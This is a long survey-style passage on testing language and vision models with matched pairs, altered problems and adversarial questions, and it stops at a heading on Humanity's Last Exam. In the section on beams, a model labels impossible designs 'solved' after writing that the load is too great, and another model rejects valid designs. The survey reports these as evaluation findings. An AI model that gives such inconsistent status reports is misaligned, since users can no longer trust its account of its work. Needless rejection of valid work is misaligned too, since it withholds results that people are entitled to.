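The most striking failure was that of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7 per cent on a standard test but got both sentences right in only 17.3 per cent of pairs like this one. Guessing at random between the two words would get both right in 25 per cent of pairs. The parser was right on 64.7 per cent of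 the original sentences and 46.0 per cent of the altered ones, so it must have got exactly one right in about three-quarters of the pairs. With only two plausible choices, that means it attached the phrase to the same word both times. It was relying on the words before the phrase and ignoring the phrase's content.

Altered items could be harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews, where the task is to say whether the reviewer liked the film, people scored 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the altered reviews, while the model fell from 93.8 to 84.2. But on Quoref, a reading test about who or what a passage refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so added difficulty may explain a good part of the model's loss.

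Failing a contrast set shows that a model can't reliably distinguish the truth from some particular alternative. Passing one shows much less, because nobody can write every nearby variant. Gardner and colleagues say that their sets "only have negative predictive power". That slightly understates their value, since a model that passes has shown that it can distinguish the alternatives in the set, though it may still fail on others.

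### Old answers and new mistakes

Scoring by pair treats all failures alike, although they can mean different things. A model that still answers £8 to the altered pen question has failed to tell the two versions apart, while one that answers £16 is also wrong but has detected a change. A report on matched pairs should therefore count repeated old answers separately from new wrong ones. This isn't possible with yes-or-no questions, because the only wrong answer to the altered question is the old one. The tester should also ask the original question several times, since a model whose answers to it already vary may give a new wrong answer without having detected any change.

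In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this for competition mathematics. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a public benchmark, and had mathematically trained doctoral students write two altered versions of each. One version, usually with new numbers, could be solved by the original method. The other looked almost the same as the original problem, but the original method no longer worked. Both versions had to have a different answer from the original. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 18 models tested.

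| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

On problems changed so that the old method no longer worked, o1-mini made 60 errors and gave the original problem's answer in only nine of them. GPT-4o did so in 14 of its 169 errors. Going by these counts, few of the models' errors came from treating the new problem as the old one.

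Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude's to the model assuming that the old conditions still held or applying the old technique without checking that it fitted. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them give presentations. The original asks for the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. The altered version also requires the second presenter to sit between the other two, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude sometimes argued that the new condition was equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

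In another case, o1-mini solved the altered equation but listed all its solutions, as the original problem had asked, when the new problem asked for only the smallest. It responded to one change but missed another, so its answer matched neither the old answer nor the correct new one. Repeating the old answer is good evidence that a model didn't discriminate between the two problems, but a model that gives a new wrong answer may also have failed to.

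Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. When the old method still worked, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58.4 to 83.2 per cent. When the old method no longer worked, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had got wrong without the solution and failed 24 it had got right. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the old solution misleading the model. Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation, though, because even without the old solution o1-mini could pass a problem on one attempt and fail it on another.

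### New numbers in school arithmetic

The MATH benchmark has one set of problems for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath-13B, a small model trained for mathematics, solved 32.3 per cent of the original problems from the training set, but only 7.3 per cent after small changes to their values that left the method the same. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2 per cent before such changes and 7.8 per cent after them. Most of its success on the training problems evidently came from memory. The stronger o1-mini showed no such gap, solving 93.9 per cent of the training problems before the changes and 93.3 per cent after them.

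The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), used easier problems. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates, and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names, the numbers or both. The researchers tested 25 models and found that scores varied between sets of versions that required the same steps. Gemma2-9B, a small model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning logically.

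All 21 models answered the same 100 original questions, so nearly all of them would do better on the originals if those were slightly easier than the new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the originals probably were easier, because the new versions contained larger numbers on the whole, although the original study had meant to keep them in the same range. They reran 20 of the models with a statistical test that took account of which template each question came from. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy, and in half of those cases the larger numbers accounted for it. Five of the eight no longer showed a significant difference in any of four new prompt formats.

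This undermines the general claim about reasoning but does not prove that the other twelve models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of two or three points can easily fail to reach significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the most dramatic finding of the 2024 study, in which adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut some models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent. Because the added clause leaves the right answer unchanged, it tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant information rather than whether it can change its answer when the right answer changes.

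Later models are much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Only one model's accuracy collapsed when irrelevant context was added, that of GPT-4o mini (2024). The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar rules

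Logic puzzles let a tester separate the story from the reasoning more cleanly, by changing either one and keeping the other. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) does this with the muddy children puzzle. In its simplest form, one of two children has mud on her forehead. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. The muddy child sees that the other's forehead is clean, so she knows that hers is muddy. When she says so, the other child can work out that he is clean, because if he were muddy, she would still be unsure.

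The researchers told the puzzle through seven stories, including three textbook classics and four they invented, one of which is about gymnasts waiting to learn whether they have reached a final. In the standard version, each of ten characters sees everyone except themselves, and a simple formula gives the answer. In the altered version, each character sees only a random selection of the others, so the solver has to track what each character could have ruled out. A program computed the right answers to all 1,400 puzzles.

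Most of the models in the main comparison solved the standard version whether the story was old or new, so memory of a particular text can't explain their success. They may still have recognised the type of puzzle and applied a known solution. Their accuracy fell sharply on the altered version. Gabay and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns, but the altered version is also inherently harder, and people would presumably do worse on it too.

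Every story in the altered version has exactly the same logic, so difficulty can't explain why a model does better on some than on others. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classics, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did better on the classics. The familiar stories seem to have hindered GPT-5, perhaps by prompting the familiar solution.

### Facts and their neighbours

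A tester has less freedom with facts. She can't make it true that someone else was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, as Marcelo Viana was. But she can ask related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, surrounded each of 2,000 facts with about eight others, such as facts about the same person's career. They asked every question many times and combined the results into a score:

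> S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of attempts on which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If a model always gets the main question right, and its four neighbours right on 100, 100, 90 and 40 per cent of attempts, it scores (0.36)^(1/4), or 0.77. If it always gets even one neighbour wrong, it scores 0.

The researchers then tried to mislead the models. The small model Qwen3-30B had answered 995 questions correctly on all 30 attempts, but misleading context reduced its accuracy on them to 33.8 per cent. In one kind of test, other supposed agents gave a wrong answer, such as that the vice-president was Jacob Palis. In a milder test with one piece of interference, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on facts in the top 35 per cent by neighbour score and by 28.8 points on those in the bottom 35 per cent. Three other models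 showed similar gaps.

This is useful evidence that an answer can be right 30 times out of 30 without being secure, but weaker evidence that the original answers were lucky. If several friends told Sam that the woman in front of him was Trudy, he might defer to them even though he could tell the twins apart, and deferring is sometimes sensible. A low score doesn't make an answer lucky either, since someone can know from a reliable list who held an office and know nothing else about that person. The score does identify isolated answers, which deserve further checks.

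### Removing the right option

A tester can change the right answer to a multiple-choice question by removing the original one from the options. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the right option. A model that has learned to associate "capital of Mongolia" with "Ulan Bator" can no longer choose Ulan Bator, and has to reject the three remaining cities to answer correctly.

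Replacing the right answer with "none of the others" cut accuracy on MMLU by an average of 57 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86 to 40 per cent, o3-mini from 89 to 65, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66 to 9. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on memory. But random guessing would have scored about 25 per cent, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models do this because test-writers often offer "none of the others" but seldom make it the right answer. A model can know the capital of Mongolia and still have this habit, so the fall in accuracy doesn't separate reliance on memory from avoidance of that option.

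A model could also score 100 per cent on the altered questions without reading them, by always choosing the new option, because that option is right every time. A matched pair would offer "none of the others" in both versions, once with Ulan Bator on the list and once without. If a pair counted only when both answers were right, a model that always chose "none of the others" would score 0, and so would a model that always avoided it.

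### Beams that must collapse

In some questions, the right response is to reject the question itself. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. A beam collapses above a certain load, and a disk bursts above a certain speed. With c for this limit and d for the load or speed stated in the problem, the margin is:

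> m = d/c − 1

The problem has an answer if m is negative, but describes an impossible design if m is positive. In one beam problem, the collapse limit was 1.701 times a reference load and the stated load was 2.211 times it, so the load exceeded the limit by 30 per cent. Two independent programs calculated every limit.

For each beam problem, the model had to find four quantities, three of which didn't depend on the stated load. The fourth was the bending moment left in the beam after loading and unloading, which has no value if the beam has collapsed. The model had to return its answers with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and it wasn't told that some problems were impossible. The researchers also asked for the limit alone in separate questions, to test whether the model could calculate it. The table shows the main results for seven of the models.

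| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Valid beams solved (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid designs rejected (of 38) | Limits calculated (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
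| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

On an ordinary benchmark with only valid beams, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 would have tied at 100 per cent. The impossible beams separate them completely. Opus 5 labelled nearly every beam "solved", whether or not the beam could exist, so the label gave a user almost no information. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because when the models were asked separately to calculate a limit, every model's typical error was 0.014 per cent or less, while some of the beams that Opus 5 accepted were 10 to 30 per cent beyond collapse.

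The valid designs also make it possible to detect the opposite mistake, rejecting designs that are valid. A model that rejected everything would get full marks on the impossible designs, just as a model that always answers "yes" gets one question in each pair right. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, almost matching Opus 5.5, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 valid designs and solved only two of the valid beams.

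A model might also have spotted the impossible designs by a shortcut, such as looking for an unusually high load. Yang and Wang therefore calculated how often a randomly chosen impossible design had a higher stated load or speed than a randomly chosen valid one. The rate was between 0.48 and 0.57, close to the half expected if the stated number offers no clue. In an earlier set they made, the stated number separated valid from impossible items almost perfectly (0.94 to 1.00), so a model could have found the flaws there without using any mechanics. Programs trained on all the stated inputs also found no consistent cue in the new set, though with so few items they could have missed a weak one.

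The valid and impossible designs came from the same generator, but each had its own dimensions and materials, so they were not matched pairs and cannot be scored by pair. The test is still useful because it shows how close to the limit an impossible design can be before a model mistakes it for a valid one. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design, including those only 0.01 per cent beyond the limit, and accepted every valid one. In a finer series of beams, Fable 5.1 accepted all six that were 0.03 per cent beyond the point of collapse and rejected all six that were 0.1 per cent beyond it. At such small margins, a model that accepts a beam may reasonably be treating the stated figures as rounded.

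A more serious ambiguity was which strength to use at the middle support, where a stronger and a weaker section meet. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but the problems left out this rule, and using the stronger one would make 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible. Opus 5 rejected only one of the other six, which were impossible under either reading. When the researchers stated the rule and told the model to treat the figures as exact, it rejected 5 of the 20 beams, compared with none in a run of the original wording at the same time. In 13 of the 15 replies that still accepted a clarified beam, the model wrote that the load was too great for the beam and then reported the problem as solved.

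### Asking only whether the beam can stand

These replies suggest that Opus 5 could often tell when a beam was impossible, and that the label "solved" didn't depend on whether it could tell. Yang and Wang tested this on 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of each impossible. In some calls they asked for the full set of answers, and in others only whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed.

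Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and no valid ones when asked only about feasibility, but it accepted 21 of the same 40 when it had to give full answers with a single status. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, rejected all 20 impossible designs and no valid ones when asked only about feasibility, though it accepted six of those 20 in full answers. GPT-6-Luna, tested on the disks, no longer rejected valid designs when asked only about feasibility, but it identified only 14 of the 20 impossible ones.

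Opus 5 can distinguish possible from impossible designs, at least of these two kinds, but its "solved" labels don't reliably come from that ability. When it correctly labels a valid beam "solved", it would have given the same label to a similar beam that was impossible. A tester who used only the full problems would underestimate what the model can tell apart, and one who used only the feasibility question would overestimate how far software can trust its labels. The feasibility question also explicitly raises the possibility of collapse, which prompts the model to consider it. An engineer would ask that question only if they already suspected a problem, and would otherwise ask for the full answers.

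It is unclear why the label doesn't match the reasoning. Opus 5 rejected 18 of 20 impossible beams when the problem also asked for three valid answers, but 14 when it asked for none. If the model accepted impossible beams to keep the valid answers that rejecting the whole problem would discard, it should have rejected more beams when there were none to keep. Giving each answer its own status helped on the original beams but not consistently on new designs.

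Penalizing errors had a stronger effect on the disk problems. When a wrong answer lost nine points and "cannot solve" lost none, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from five, and didn't reject any valid ones. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 valid beam problems under the same rule, so a penalty can make a model reject more problems without making it better at telling valid ones from impossible ones.

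### How pairs go wrong

An altered question that is harder than the original will lower scores even if the model tells the two apart perfectly. Huang and colleagues asked for alterations that defeated the old method and also required more advanced skills, so the 16-point fall for o1-mini combines the effects of greater difficulty and of resemblance to the original. A tester can separate these effects by adding a new problem that is as hard as the altered one but doesn't resemble a familiar one. If the model solves the new problem and fails the altered one, the resemblance probably caused the failure. Testing people on both versions, as Gardner and colleagues did, is a rougher check, since people and models find different things hard.

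Errors in the answer key lower scores more when questions are scored in pairs than when they are scored singly. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, and the errors fall at random, about 10 per cent of the pairs contain at least one error. A model that answered every question correctly would then score 95 per cent by item but only about 90 per cent by pair. Careful human checking is expensive, so benchmark developers are tempted to have language models do it.

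*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tests this on pairs of sentences, one meant to be grammatical and the other not. A model scores a point if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Tang and Qu had individual judgements from about 20 people on each of 348 English pairs and about 12 people on each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs. At least half of the people judging a pair disagreed with the intended answer for 5.5 per cent of the English pairs and 6.6 per cent of the French ones.

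Three language models then chose the better sentence in each pair. On the English pairs, they agreed with the majority of people 93.7 to 95.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a checker that approved every intended answer would do about as well, since so few were in dispute. The models caught 9 to 20 per cent of the disputed pairs, while a single person caught 47 per cent.

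Models caught more of the disputed pairs when they rated each sentence separately, but they also flagged many good ones. In the French set, the chosen checker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, flagged 426 pairs, of which only 85 were disputed, and approved 27 other disputed pairs. Ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on the human-supported pairs that the checker had flagged than on those it had approved. The checker and these models tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

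Deleting the flagged pairs from both sets raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. A smaller experiment in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, gave a similar result. The models' ranking hardly changed, so such a benchmark could still show which model is best. But it would exaggerate how close the models are to human judgement, because it would lack many of the pairs that people can tell apart and models can't. Tang and Qu tested models with at most nine billion parameters, and stronger ones may share fewer of the checker's mistakes. For now, a developer can use a model to find doubtful pairs, but should have people decide which to remove.

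## Changing the image while keeping the question

A tester can keep the question the same and change the picture. Suppose she shows a vision model a yellow banana and asks what colour it is. If the model answers "yellow", she can't tell whether it used the picture or its language prior, meaning the answer it would give from text alone. Showing it a green banana can settle this, while withholding the image can't. The question is the same, so the language prior is too, and if the model now reliably answers "green", it must be using the picture.

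With yes-or-no questions, we can work out how well a model could do without using the pictures at all. Asked "Is the banana yellow?", it would answer "yes" with the same probability p both times, so its probability of being right about both pictures would be:

> p × (1 − p)

This is never more than 1/4, so no such model can beat random guessing.

A model might also change its answer just because the second picture looks unusual. To check for this, the tester can add a third picture that looks different but has the same right answer as the first, such as a yellow banana on a striped plate. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies the same test to optical illusions. A reliable model should change its answer when an edit changes the right answer and keep it otherwise, but many models gave the same answer in both cases.

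### Two pictures and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) varies both the picture and the words. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs, each with its own caption. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that ignores word order can't tell the captions apart.

The models they tested give every combination of a caption and an image a number for how well the two match. Let caption C₀ belong to image I₀ and caption C₁ to image I₁, and let s(C, I) be the match score. A model earns the text score if it prefers the right caption for each image:

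> s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

It earns the image score if it prefers the right image for each caption:

> s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)

It earns the group score if it does both. The table gives made-up match scores for one example.

| Caption | Photo of a mug in grass | Photo of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.60 | 0.70 |
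| "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.50 | 0.80 |

For each photo, this model gives the right caption a higher number than the wrong one, so it earns the text score. But it gives the second photo a higher number than the first with both captions, so it earns neither the image score nor the group score.

Suppose the four numbers fall in a random order, with no ties. The text score requires two comparisons to come out right. Each does so half the time, and the two are independent because they share no numbers, so the chance level is 1/4. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires both correct combinations to rank above both wrong ones. Only one of the six possible top pairs meets this requirement, so the chance level is 1/6.

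A model that guesses has a 1/6 chance of earning both the text score and the image score. This is higher than 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, because the two scores use the same four numbers, so a model that has earned the text score by luck has a 2/3 chance of earning the image score too. A model that answered four separate yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would have a 1/16 chance of getting them all right. Separate questions are also harder for a model that is not guessing. A model that gives the correct combinations 0.90 and 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.75 and 0.70 earns the group score, but it might still answer "yes" all four times if asked whether each caption fits each photo.

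Crowd workers reached a text score of 89.5 per cent, an image score of 88.5 and a group score of 85.5. The best scores by any model were 38.0, 20.5 and 14.5 per cent, so every model's group score was below chance. A model that always prefers one photo, whatever the caption, can never earn the image score, and this preference probably lowered the results. When both photos came from the same series, most models had a group score of zero. All the models date from 2022 or earlier.

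### Four answers that must all be right

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses ordinary questions instead of match scores. It searched existing collections of captioned photographs for pairs that models such as CLIP matched with the wrong captions. CLIP is an OpenAI model that measures how well an image fits a text. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write one question with the answer "yes" for the first photo and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. Some pairs have multiple-choice questions with two options instead. Two people answered every question for each photo, and *NaturalBench* kept an item only if both gave the intended answer.

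This produced 7,600 English items in groups of four, with each group pairing two photos with two questions. A model earns the question score if it answers one question correctly for both photos, the image score if it answers both questions correctly for one photo, and the group score if it answers all four items correctly.

| | Single answers | Question score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
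| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

The small model BLIP-2 scored above chance on single answers but well below it on the other three scores. This happens when a model tends to give the same answer for both photos in a pair, because exactly one of those answers is right. LLaVA-1.5 shows the same tendency, but more weakly. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right about both photos 47 per cent of the time (0.689²), but the actual figure was 39.6 per cent. For o3, the expected figure is 74.1 per cent and the actual one 73.4, so there is little sign that it repeated answers regardless of the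 photo.

The best result in the paper is o3's 55.1 per cent in 2025, and stronger models have come out since. The score also doesn't measure how often a model misreads ordinary photographs, because the developers chose pairs that had already confused other models. Many of the open models on the list use CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, so the pairs may have been especially hard for them.

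### Pictures that contradict the expected answer

NaturalBench mostly uses photographs of ordinary scenes, where a model's expectations may be weak. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark that uses images to contradict strong expectations. It has 300 questions with three computer-generated images each. For example, "What's the tall animal with the longest neck shown?" suggests the answer "giraffe", which is correct for one image. In the other two, a different animal, such as a camel, has the longest neck. The model has to answer in one word, without a list of options.

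GPT-4o answered correctly for 91.0 per cent of the images that fitted the expectation, but for only 66.2 per cent of those that contradicted it. Without any images, it scored 92.3 and 0 per cent respectively. A benchmark of only expected images would therefore have shown almost no difference between GPT-4o with and without images, although its score on the unexpected ones shows that it often used them. People scored above 98 per cent on both kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models on the unexpected images, with 70.0 per cent. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

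Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found much worse results when they made small changes to pictures of familiar things. They gave 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third, added stripes to shoe logos, removed stars from flags and took pieces off chessboards. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 100 per cent on the unaltered pictures. The models averaged 17.05 per cent on the altered ones overall and 2.12 per cent on the altered animals. Across the benchmark, 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the familiar number or pattern.

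Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, one of the seven categories, inflate the overall average. The models scored 50.87 per cent on them, and without them the average falls to 11.4 per cent. The illusions are also the clearest example of matched pairs. Half the pictures show the classic figure, such as two equal circles that look unequal, and the other half show an altered version in which the circles really are unequal. The models were right about 78 per cent of the classic figures and 24 per cent of the altered ones. Since they gave the textbook answer for the other 76 per cent of the altered figures, changing the picture made almost no difference to their answers.

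Some of the altered pictures are hard for people too, who scored from about 45 to 96 per cent on the benchmark under a time limit. But if the models made errors only because the legs were hard to make out, we would expect them to sometimes answer three or six, and their errors don't fit that pattern.

Newer models make this mistake less often. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several on 128 questions from the same benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 62.8 per cent correctly, GPT-6 Luna 50.8 per cent and the open model Qwen3.8-27B 74.7 per cent. These figures can't be compared exactly with 17.05 per cent, because the 128 questions may be easier or harder than the whole benchmark. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, but perception errors also caused most of stronger models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

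A high score on altered pictures alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Vo and colleagues added exactly one leg to every animal they altered, so a model that always answered one more than the usual number would get full marks without counting. As such tests become well known, developers may well train models to expect alterations. Testers should therefore include an unaltered picture of each animal and give credit only when the model answers correctly for both pictures.

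### Losing the difference in the image encoder

A model may fail such a pair because its image encoder gave both pictures nearly the same numbers. If the numbers were identical, the rest of the model would receive the same input both times, and its probability of being right about both pictures could not exceed 1/4, the limit for a model given no pictures.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a way to find pairs at risk of this. Most open vision models of the time used CLIP's encoder unchanged. The researchers compared it with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, and collected pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar and DINOv2 as different. They identified the visible difference in each of these "CLIP-blind pairs" and wrote questions about it. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both images, and all the models tested struggled, including GPT-4V.

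The result is consistent with the encoder dropping the detail, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4V's encoder, so GPT-4V's failures may have another cause. Even in an open model, the language part often receives separate numbers for each patch of the image, and these can preserve a detail that a single summary of the whole image leaves out.

A more direct check is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the encoder's output. If a well-trained probe can't tell the two pictures apart, the detail is probably missing from that output. If it can, the encoder has kept the detail, and the model must have failed to use it later.

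### Keeping the difference but not using it

Vo and colleagues ran such a probe on the leg-counting pictures, and it reached 95.26 per cent. They conclude that encoders capture the extra leg and that the language part of the model overrides it. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites other research that also points to the language part. The evidence is indirect for the five commercial models, since outsiders can't examine their encoders. A probe can also learn a shortcut, such as traces left by the program that drew the extra leg, so it needs testing on pictures where those traces don't reveal the answer.

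Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion without a probe. Removing the background from the pictures raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent and reduced the share of familiar answers from 75.7 to 35.12 per cent. The objects to be counted were still there, so the models must already have been able to count some of them. The background seems to have helped the models recognise the subject and recall the usual number.

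A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can look for information too weak to change the answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent for the photo where "yes" is correct and 70 per cent for the photo where it is wrong. It will usually answer "yes" to both, but the probability is still higher for the correct photo. *NaturalBench* measures this by adjusting the cut-off between the two answers until the model gives a different answer for each photo. GPT-4o's question score then rises from 65.0 to 94.0 per cent, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 38.6 to 86.2.

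Part of that rise comes from making the task easier. When the two answers must differ, there are only two ways to assign them, so the chance level rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4o's score still rises from 53 to 88 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's from 18 to 72. Both models evidently extracted far more information from the photos than their ordinary answers showed. But this doesn't help someone who asks about a single photo, because finding the right cut-off requires the other photo for comparison.

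Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure by repairing them one at a time. One change to the internal settings of Qwen3.8-27B gave the model a finer view of the image, and another added a procedure for counting what is visible instead of relying on the usual number. On the 128 questions, the model's score rose from 74.7 per cent to 78.4 with the finer view alone, 81.0 with the counting procedure alone, and 91.1 with both.

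Two of the pictures show the contrast. One was of an Audi with five rings in its logo instead of four. The original model answered "four" in all ten attempts, and it did the same in all five attempts with the finer view. With both the finer view and the counting procedure, the model was right in six attempts out of seven. The other picture was of a wolf, and the original model was wrong all ten times. The counting procedure alone didn't help in three attempts, but the finer view alone gave the right answer in all five. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases partly because they were hard, so the cases show that both failures occur in one model but not how common each is.

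### Misreading the question

A model may also distinguish the images correctly but fail to follow the instructions. Cambrian-8B, a small open model, scored 8.7 per cent on ViLP's unexpected images, and in 62 per cent of cases it didn't give the required one-word answer. Luo and colleagues read these replies and found that many were correct in substance. Counting those as correct would raise the score to 47.9 per cent.

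Even GPT-4o may have misread some of the questions. In the main version of ViLP, each question follows a sentence that points to the expected answer. This sentence should make questions about the unexpected images harder, and it did for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but GPT-4o scored higher with it (66.2 per cent) than without it (56.0 per cent). Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence clarified what the question was about.

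The tester can check for misreading by replacing each picture with an accurate written description and asking the same question. If the model still gets it wrong, the problem is in the language or the reasoning. If it gets the written version right and the picture wrong, she should examine the encoder and how the model uses its output.

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) object in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that many of the benchmark's examples require more than matching word order to a scene. One pair depends on recognising the French words for "hot" and "cold", and another on knowing that lizards are cold-blooded. Some captions are so awkward that hardly anyone would write them, and in 38 examples the decisive detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see.

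In other examples, a caption fits both photos to some extent, and the right match is clear only to someone who sees both captions and both photos together, which neither the models nor the crowd workers did. A competent observer could therefore fail such an example. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photos, although the experts who wrote the example meant it for only one.

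Diwan and colleagues checked all 400 examples for such complications and found none in 171. They tested three models on those examples, and none beat chance on all three scores. So the complications don't fully explain the models' failure, but they do make the overall score a poor measure of whether a model understands word order. Some models were also bad at matching in general. Given one caption and all 800 photos, CLIP ranked the right photo in its top ten 81.3 per cent of the time, but LXMERT did so only 26.5 per cent of the time. LXMERT's low score on Winoground is therefore weak evidence about its grasp of word order in particular.

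To see whether the models could tell the captions apart, Diwan and colleagues wrote several paraphrases of each one and examined how the models represented them. In LXMERT, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of its partner 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent when the paraphrases were split at random. Yet using the paraphrases raised LXMERT's group score only from 2.75 to 3.25 per cent. They conclude that the main difficulty is probably combining text with images. However, they didn't run the same test on the photos, so the models may instead have lost the difference between the photos before combining them with the text.

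## Searching for failures with adversarial questions and red-teaming

NaturalBench found its photographs by looking for pairs that had confused CLIP. A tester can do the same in any subject, even without knowing which alternatives a model mistakes for the truth. She writes a question, or has a program generate one, and puts it to a reference model. If the model answers correctly, she rewrites or discards the question. If it answers wrongly, someone checks that the intended answer is right before the question goes into the benchmark. Researchers call such questions adversarial.

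Adversarial filtering, an early method, automated the search. For HellaSwag, in 2019, one program generated many wrong continuations of a text, and a second classified continuations as real or generated. The developers replaced the wrong continuations that the second program identified until it misclassified most of those left. This removes only the cues that the second program can use, and the guesser trained on the options alone later used many others in HellaSwag.

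Adversarial NLI (ANLI) brought people into the search for model failures in 2020. A writer received a premise and a label, such as "false", and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but a model would get wrong. Other people then checked the label. The developers ran three rounds against increasingly strong models. Dynabench, a website launched soon afterwards, let people write questions against current models for several tasks.

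### Humanity's Last Exam

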